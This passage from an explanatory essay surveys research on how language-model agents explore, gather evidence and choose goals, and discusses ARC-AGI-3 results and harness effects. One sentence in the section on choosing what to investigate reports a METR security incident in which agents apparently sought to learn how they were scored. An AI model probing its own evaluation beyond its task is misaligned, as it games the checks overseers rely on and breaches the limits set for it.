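Narrow training made agents less inclined to seek information. Engländer and colleagues trained some copies of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model on AppWorld tasks and others on a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copies solved 44% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 35% for the broadly trained copies, but they used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. Given ten attempts at each task, the narrowly trained copies solved slightly fewer tasks than the others, probably because their attempts were too similar. Three other training methods, all meant to make models respond to what they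 observe, did not increase use of the solution.

None of these models was among the strongest even in April 2026, and far more capable ones have followed, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Longer reasoning helped on the coding benchmarks, which suggests that newer models would do better on them. There is less reason to expect this on AppWorld, where longer reasoning hardly helped.

### Trying the alternatives

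An agent that ignores a planted file misses information it could get with almost no effort. In the game with ten levers, by contrast, the agent has to use up a pull to learn about an option. Researchers have given language models many games of this kind.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main game, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, so telling them apart took many presses. In more than 60% of runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and never returned to it.

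A player can easily make this mistake without doing anything foolish on any single turn. Suppose she presses each button once and from then on always presses the one with the highest average. The best button pays nothing on its first press 40% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the other four has paid is 87%. If both happen, she will never press the best button again, because its average is zero and the other button's average can never fall that low. The probability of this is

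$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 0.35$$

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of model and prompt. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when given a hint to explore, a running summary of each button's results, and room to reason step by step.

Reasoning models do better in some settings. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models that think before answering explored uncertain options about as purposefully as people did when the payoffs stayed the same, but not when the payoffs changed over time.

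By 2026 even fairly small models could play the simplest of these games well, as long as the options had meaningless names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options with rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and scored each player from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours whichever option might plausibly be best.

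Austin and colleagues then named the options "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". When the names were accurate, Qwen3-32B scored 0.00 because it chose the best option every time. When they swapped "Highest" and "Lowest", it scored 0.79, much worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by always choosing the middle option. Gemini scored 0.27. Payoffs in these runs never varied, so although it was reasonable to start with "Highest", trying each alternative once would have shown that the names were false.

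The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues made all the payoffs negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the differences between the options stayed the same. Apparently, any negative payoff prompts a model to try another option, but a model that has seen only a payoff of 25 treats it as good enough. Like the player who always takes the safe option, it then doesn't find out whether another option pays more.

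LLM agents also commit early when they choose between other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose one of two partners to do a job in each of 50 rounds. Agents usually settled on one partner within a few rounds and stayed with it to the end, and in many of the 30 runs they chose the worse one.

Larger search problems are harder still. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents three that contain traps. In the first, the player looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In the second, the player explores a branching tree in which some branches give high rewards early and then level off, while others start low and end high. In the third, the player sets a row of true-or-false switches to satisfy hidden conditions, one of which counts many times more than the others. For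 each problem, the paper also gives a simple rule of a few lines, such as "sample points all over the curve, then search near the best one". The table shows each player's best result in 36 tries, as a share of the maximum.

| Player | Curve | Tree | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini with more reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
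| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Simple rule | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

In the failures that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined, models stuck with their early choices. On the curve, a model found a moderate peak early and spent most of its remaining tries nearby. In the tree, it followed whichever branch it had entered to the end. Models did better when the researchers split the tries among several separate runs and kept the best result. They prove that splitting the tries would not help an ideal searcher on these problems, so the improvement suggests that single runs commit too soon. The figures come from one example of each problem, but tests on 50 examples showed the same trends.

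### Gathering evidence and reasoning from it

In most of these games, a low score can mean that the player collected the wrong evidence or drew the wrong conclusion. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these two errors. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then must name the biased button. The presses themselves earn nothing, and sometimes the game blocks some of the buttons.

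Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses button A and sees red, its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

If she sees green, it drops to about 6%, and each of the others rises to about 31%. With these odds, the best policy is to press whichever available button is currently most likely. A player who does this and reasons perfectly is right 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who completed the study were right about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

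Guiomar and colleagues measured how well a player gathered evidence by giving its presses and their results to a perfect reasoner. The gap between the reasoner's success and the best possible was the loss from poor evidence, and any further loss came from the player's own reasoning. Letting models reason at length cut the loss from poor reasoning by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. Several models then matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model gathered worse evidence than people did. This difference in evidence was statistically significant in all but one of the 36 combinations of model and setting.

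Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Even late in the game, the button it pressed had on average only about a 25% chance of being the biased one. With extended reasoning, that figure rose to 61% after 15 rounds, and the button it finally named had an 80% chance of being right. A model can therefore score well on benchmarks that supply all the evidence and still be mediocre at gathering evidence itself, although the best models of early 2026 were not far behind people.

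A model's stated intention to explore is a poor guide to whether it does. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes models that propose biochemical designs and learn how well each one works. Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning models' traces. But the strength of the stated intention did not correlate with how rare or novel the models' choices were, and it correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered.

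Training for success at tasks can make agents explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents could explore an environment without being given a task. The small model Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% of the coverage checkpoints before ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8% after it. The same model learned to give up early success in Minesweeper when its training gave credit for later attempts, so the difference probably lies in what the training rewards.

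### Goals that nobody set

Most of these tests tell the model what to find. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players choose their own goals. The game has six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. On each of 144 turns, the player chooses a potion to attempt, picks the ingredients and learns whether the recipe was right. The game ends with a surprise test on all six potions. The 175 people who played got no extra pay or credit for learning recipes.

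| Player | Correct while choosing freely | Correct in the surprise test | Turns that repeated the previous potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and made the same potion over and over. Its median score in the surprise test was 17%, the score a player gets for knowing one recipe out of six. People failed more often during the free phase because they kept moving on to potions they had not yet mastered.

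GPT-5's behaviour was sensible if the aim was to fill as many flasks as possible, and players were never told to learn every recipe. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models have a drive to learn than about whether they can explore when they have a reason to. It still illustrates the disadvantage that premise 4 describes. Players could not know during the free phase how the other five recipes would be useful, but those who had learned them anyway did far better on the test.

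Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything, so not all language models show the narrow pattern. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, which may have held it back. When Molinaro and colleagues let it reason in up to 100 words before each choice, its test score rose only to 32%. They later had GPT-5.4 play through a web page like the one people had used, and it scored 18%. But it was also right only 27% of the time during the free phase, so it may simply have struggled with the game in that form.

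### Questions in conversation

Chatbots can also seek information by asking the user. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, October 2026) classified the questions in four public collections of conversations. It counted a question as curiosity-oriented if it asked about a gap in knowledge, a cause, an alternative, an assumption, another person's point of view or a hypothetical case. Between 17% and 28% of the questions qualified, depending on the collection. Many of the others asked for details of the task or offered to continue. A language model sorted the questions, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 92% of the time about whether a question was curiosity-oriented.

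These are shares of the questions asked, so they do not measure how often a chatbot asks questions. In one of the four collections, people wrote the assistant's replies. The others include replies from early models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, and Borah and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for newer models.

The categories also fit premise 3 badly. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curiosity-oriented, although its main purpose is to make the user think. The chatbot needs the answer to "What topic should this be about?", but that question does not count. If an assistant in the bookkeeper's job asked who signs the invoices, its question might well be excluded too. A chatbot could therefore ask for everything it needs and still have a low share of curiosity-oriented questions.

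Users would not always welcome more questions either. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people alternative replies to real messages. They most often preferred a direct answer, but they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking about the subject. They were more open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work than when the user wanted an explanation.

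### Choosing what to investigate

In a larger investigation, the most important question may be which problem to work on. In AI's greatest research successes, people have mostly made that choice. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, explained in *New Math from OpenAI* the same month that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model presumably had to decide which approaches to try for each problem, but not which problems were worth solving.

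Amayuelas and colleagues make the same distinction for other research systems. AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs, and The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers, choose many of their own intermediate steps, but people define the problem and the measure of success. They think AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own subject. Without a set research goal, it decides which hypotheses to pursue according to how much each result changes its language model's beliefs, though people still supply the data.

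AI agents sometimes look into things that nobody asked about. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a security incident and found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how they were scored.

Judging which research is worth doing is a separate skill from solving problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this skill by asking a model to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

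Random guessing on the 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times out of twenty. The best score in August is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and small differences between models mean little. Even so, models that had become much better at solving problems showed no sign of improving at this task. One possible reason is that a proof can be checked in days or less, so training can reward correct ones, while the value of a research proposal may stay uncertain for years.

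The fifth condition of Amayuelas and colleagues requires more than premise 4 does. Most people who are good at their jobs do not choose their employer's problems, and a bookkeeper who reads old files on a slow afternoon needs only a rough sense of where something useful might be. *TASTE* measures a specialist's judgement about a young field, on which experts often disagree. A model could do badly on it and still know where to look for useful information.

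## Games without instructions: a test of both properties

A system that is flexible and good at seeking information should be able to win an unfamiliar game without instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, makes the benchmark, which reflects Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games: 25 that anyone can play, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

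The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. The game waits for each move. A language model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

In the game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container, some paint and a small pattern in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover what these keys do, guess that the aim is to reproduce the pattern, and work out which way to turn the container before each dip.

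ARC Prize wanted the games to test four abilities. Exploration means acting to find things out, and modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what happens next. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for. Planning and execution means finding a route to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens. A player needs to seek information (premise 3) to learn the controls, and needs flexibility (premise 2) to drop a theory that proves wrong.

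The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge helps little. They also tried to keep the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

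### How people did

ARC Prize tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received at least $115 for attending, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

People can solve 100% of the games, according to ARC Prize, in the sense that at least two people solved each one. A typical person solves far fewer. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

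### Why the score counts actions

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it used:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the player took and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize first used the second-best person as the baseline, but in one level a blind early choice could make that baseline impossible to match. An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed 100%.

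Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions, and a player who already knew the rules would need 12. A player who learns the rules in 8 actions uses 20 in all and scores 100%. One who takes 28 actions to learn them uses 40 in all and scores $(20/40)^2 = 25\%$. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline, here 100 actions, when completing the level would score 4%.

Trying actions blindly therefore scores almost nothing, even when it would eventually succeed. It also seldom succeeds, because ARC Prize's standard was that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on some opening levels. A useful experiment, however, can improve the score. An exploratory action uses one move, so within a level it is worth taking if the player expects it to save more than one move later.

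Exploring early can be worthwhile even if it saves no actions straight away. In a game with six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions, using five extra actions on level 1 reduces that level's score from 100% to 64% and the game's score by 1.7 percentage points. If what the player learns prevents five wasted actions on level 6, the game's score is 10.3 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The bookkeeper's afternoon with the old files involves the same trade-off on a larger scale, although what the player learns is at least likely to be relevant to the game.

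Players had to find this balance without knowing the formula. People earned their bonus for solving games, no matter how many actions they used, and models never see their score. The formula also doesn't count thinking time, so a model can reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score.

### From below 1% to 100%

When the test launched in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%, and eight months later one scored 100%. The table gives results on the semi-private games. They come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its reports on individual models, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize began reporting in September, also keeps the model's private reasoning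 between moves and summarises long histories.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
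| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller models still fail. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55% on the games, although it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few worked examples. The player is given all the evidence in those puzzles but has to collect it in the games. The low score may also reflect trouble with long histories, but a model can be good at inferring rules from examples and still be unable to play the games.

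### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays from the public games. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare that strategy with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of failure recurred.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but never worked out what the effect was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the container in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

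Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout and spent its actions testing Breakout's rules. At other times, models treated the games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

The remaining failure was winning a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The next level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus built on its mistake, concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

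The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to adopt one theory early and act on it whatever happened, much as some of Ye's agents kept using a group of tools that had stopped working. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but did not settle on it. In ar25, it described the mirror effect that the game depends on, then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

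These examples are mostly failures to use evidence. After six steps in cd82, the model already had the two observations it needed. The low scores of early 2026 therefore show a lack of flexibility more clearly than a lack of information-seeking.

### What GPT-6 Astra did

GPT-6 Astra turned its observations into precise rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game and used it in the notes it carried forward. In s5i5, a game about mechanisms that extend and retract, it recorded each part's length, the cell that operated it, and the order of its planned changes. Other models had written similar but less exact notes.

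With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who never completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize found that leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people. It had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even once they could win.

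A model may need few actions because it chose its experiments well or because it guessed well enough not to need them, and the score doesn't show which. But ARC Prize could see Astra checking its theories when it played with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs during the game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to fight and to predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Amayuelas and colleagues look for this kind of comparison when they test whether an agent is curious, but they also require the agent to choose actions partly for what it will learn from them.

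Practice on similar games could explain some of Astra's success. The designers suspect that models had such practice for their earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them and train on the solutions, millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grid, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers tried to make such practice less useful by giving the private games few rules in common with the public ones.

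After heavy practice, a player would still have to find out what the third key does in the next game, though she would make better first guesses and need fewer tests.

### The same weights in different harnesses

Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the harness, with no change to the model's weights. OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, played these games so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the official harness. One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

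The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most the last 42 screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

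This suggests another explanation for the failures in May. GPT-5.5 tended to reopen settled questions, as one would expect of a player who kept forgetting why she had settled them. ARC Prize did not rerun GPT-5.5 with its reasoning preserved, so nobody knows how much of the problem was due to forgetting.

Astra's results at different reasoning settings also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 96.7% came with reasoning effort set to none and still far exceeded the best score in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model that does not reason in private has to put its thoughts in its visible reply, which the harness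 keeps.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further than restoring memory. Their harness, Schema, requires a model to write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. They reported in July, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, and that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99%. GPT-5.6 Sol has thus scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games with the same weights.

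There are two reasons to discount the last figure somewhat. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while they built the harness, and ARC Prize has shown how misleading this can be. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game, bp35, it scored 0% either way.

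The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This is a sensible way to decide who deserves credit for a score, because a harness that contains a strategy for the games adds its designers' flexibility to the model's, while one that only preserves the model's thoughts contains no information about how to win.

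If flexibility is a pattern of behaviour, it belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone, because the harness determines what history the network can respond to. If an employer took away the bookkeeper's notes and wiped her memory after every invoice, the employer would correctly judge her to be rigid under those conditions.

The network still limits what a harness can achieve. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, and most of that rise must have come from better models. Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize with a small model that plays by writing code. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and to using images. The team's handmade tools did more harm than good. Its harness continually deleted the oldest messages, a practice that had hurt GPT-5.6 Sol, so the effect of one feature depends on the rest of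 the system.

The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas would pass from harnesses into models. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Something similar seems to have happened here within months. In July, Schema had to make models write the rules of a game as a program, and by September Astra was writing such programs in a harness that gave it somewhere to run them.

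The competition shows how much a system can do without changing its weights in response to the games. Entrants had to run their systems on limited hardware with no internet connection. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses an open model that tests its theories with short batches of actions and writes confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable programs to files, which remain available when the context is full. No part of the system trains on the test games, and it has no separately trained policy for exploring. It still seeks information effectively, which is further evidence that a system can do so without a special reward for discovery.

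### What the games leave out

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The player needs only one trial to learn what a key does in a given situation, and never has to judge whether a surprising result was luck. In the games with levers and buttons, by contrast, varying payoffs caused much of the difficulty. An agent that sought surprise for its own sake would also avoid the noisy TV problem here, because nothing on the screen is random.

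The games are also closed-ended. Each has a goal that its designers chose and that the player knows can be reached. "Goal-setting" in this benchmark means inferring the designers' goal from clues, which is much easier than deciding what is worth pursuing. Players don't have to decide whether the game deserves their attention, or whether to stop investigating because there is nothing to find. The bookkeeper faced both decisions, since her old files might have contained nothing of interest and she had other things to do.

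Mistakes also do little harm in these games. A player who botches a level can reset it and lose only some actions, whereas a bookkeeper who tests the payment system by sending money to the wrong supplier may not get it back. Thinking doesn't lower the score, but it is expensive in practice. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

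ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, partly because the games have a narrow format. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

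GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on these games, but it scored below chance on *TASTE*. So there is no sign yet that skill at finding hidden rules carries over to choosing between research proposals.
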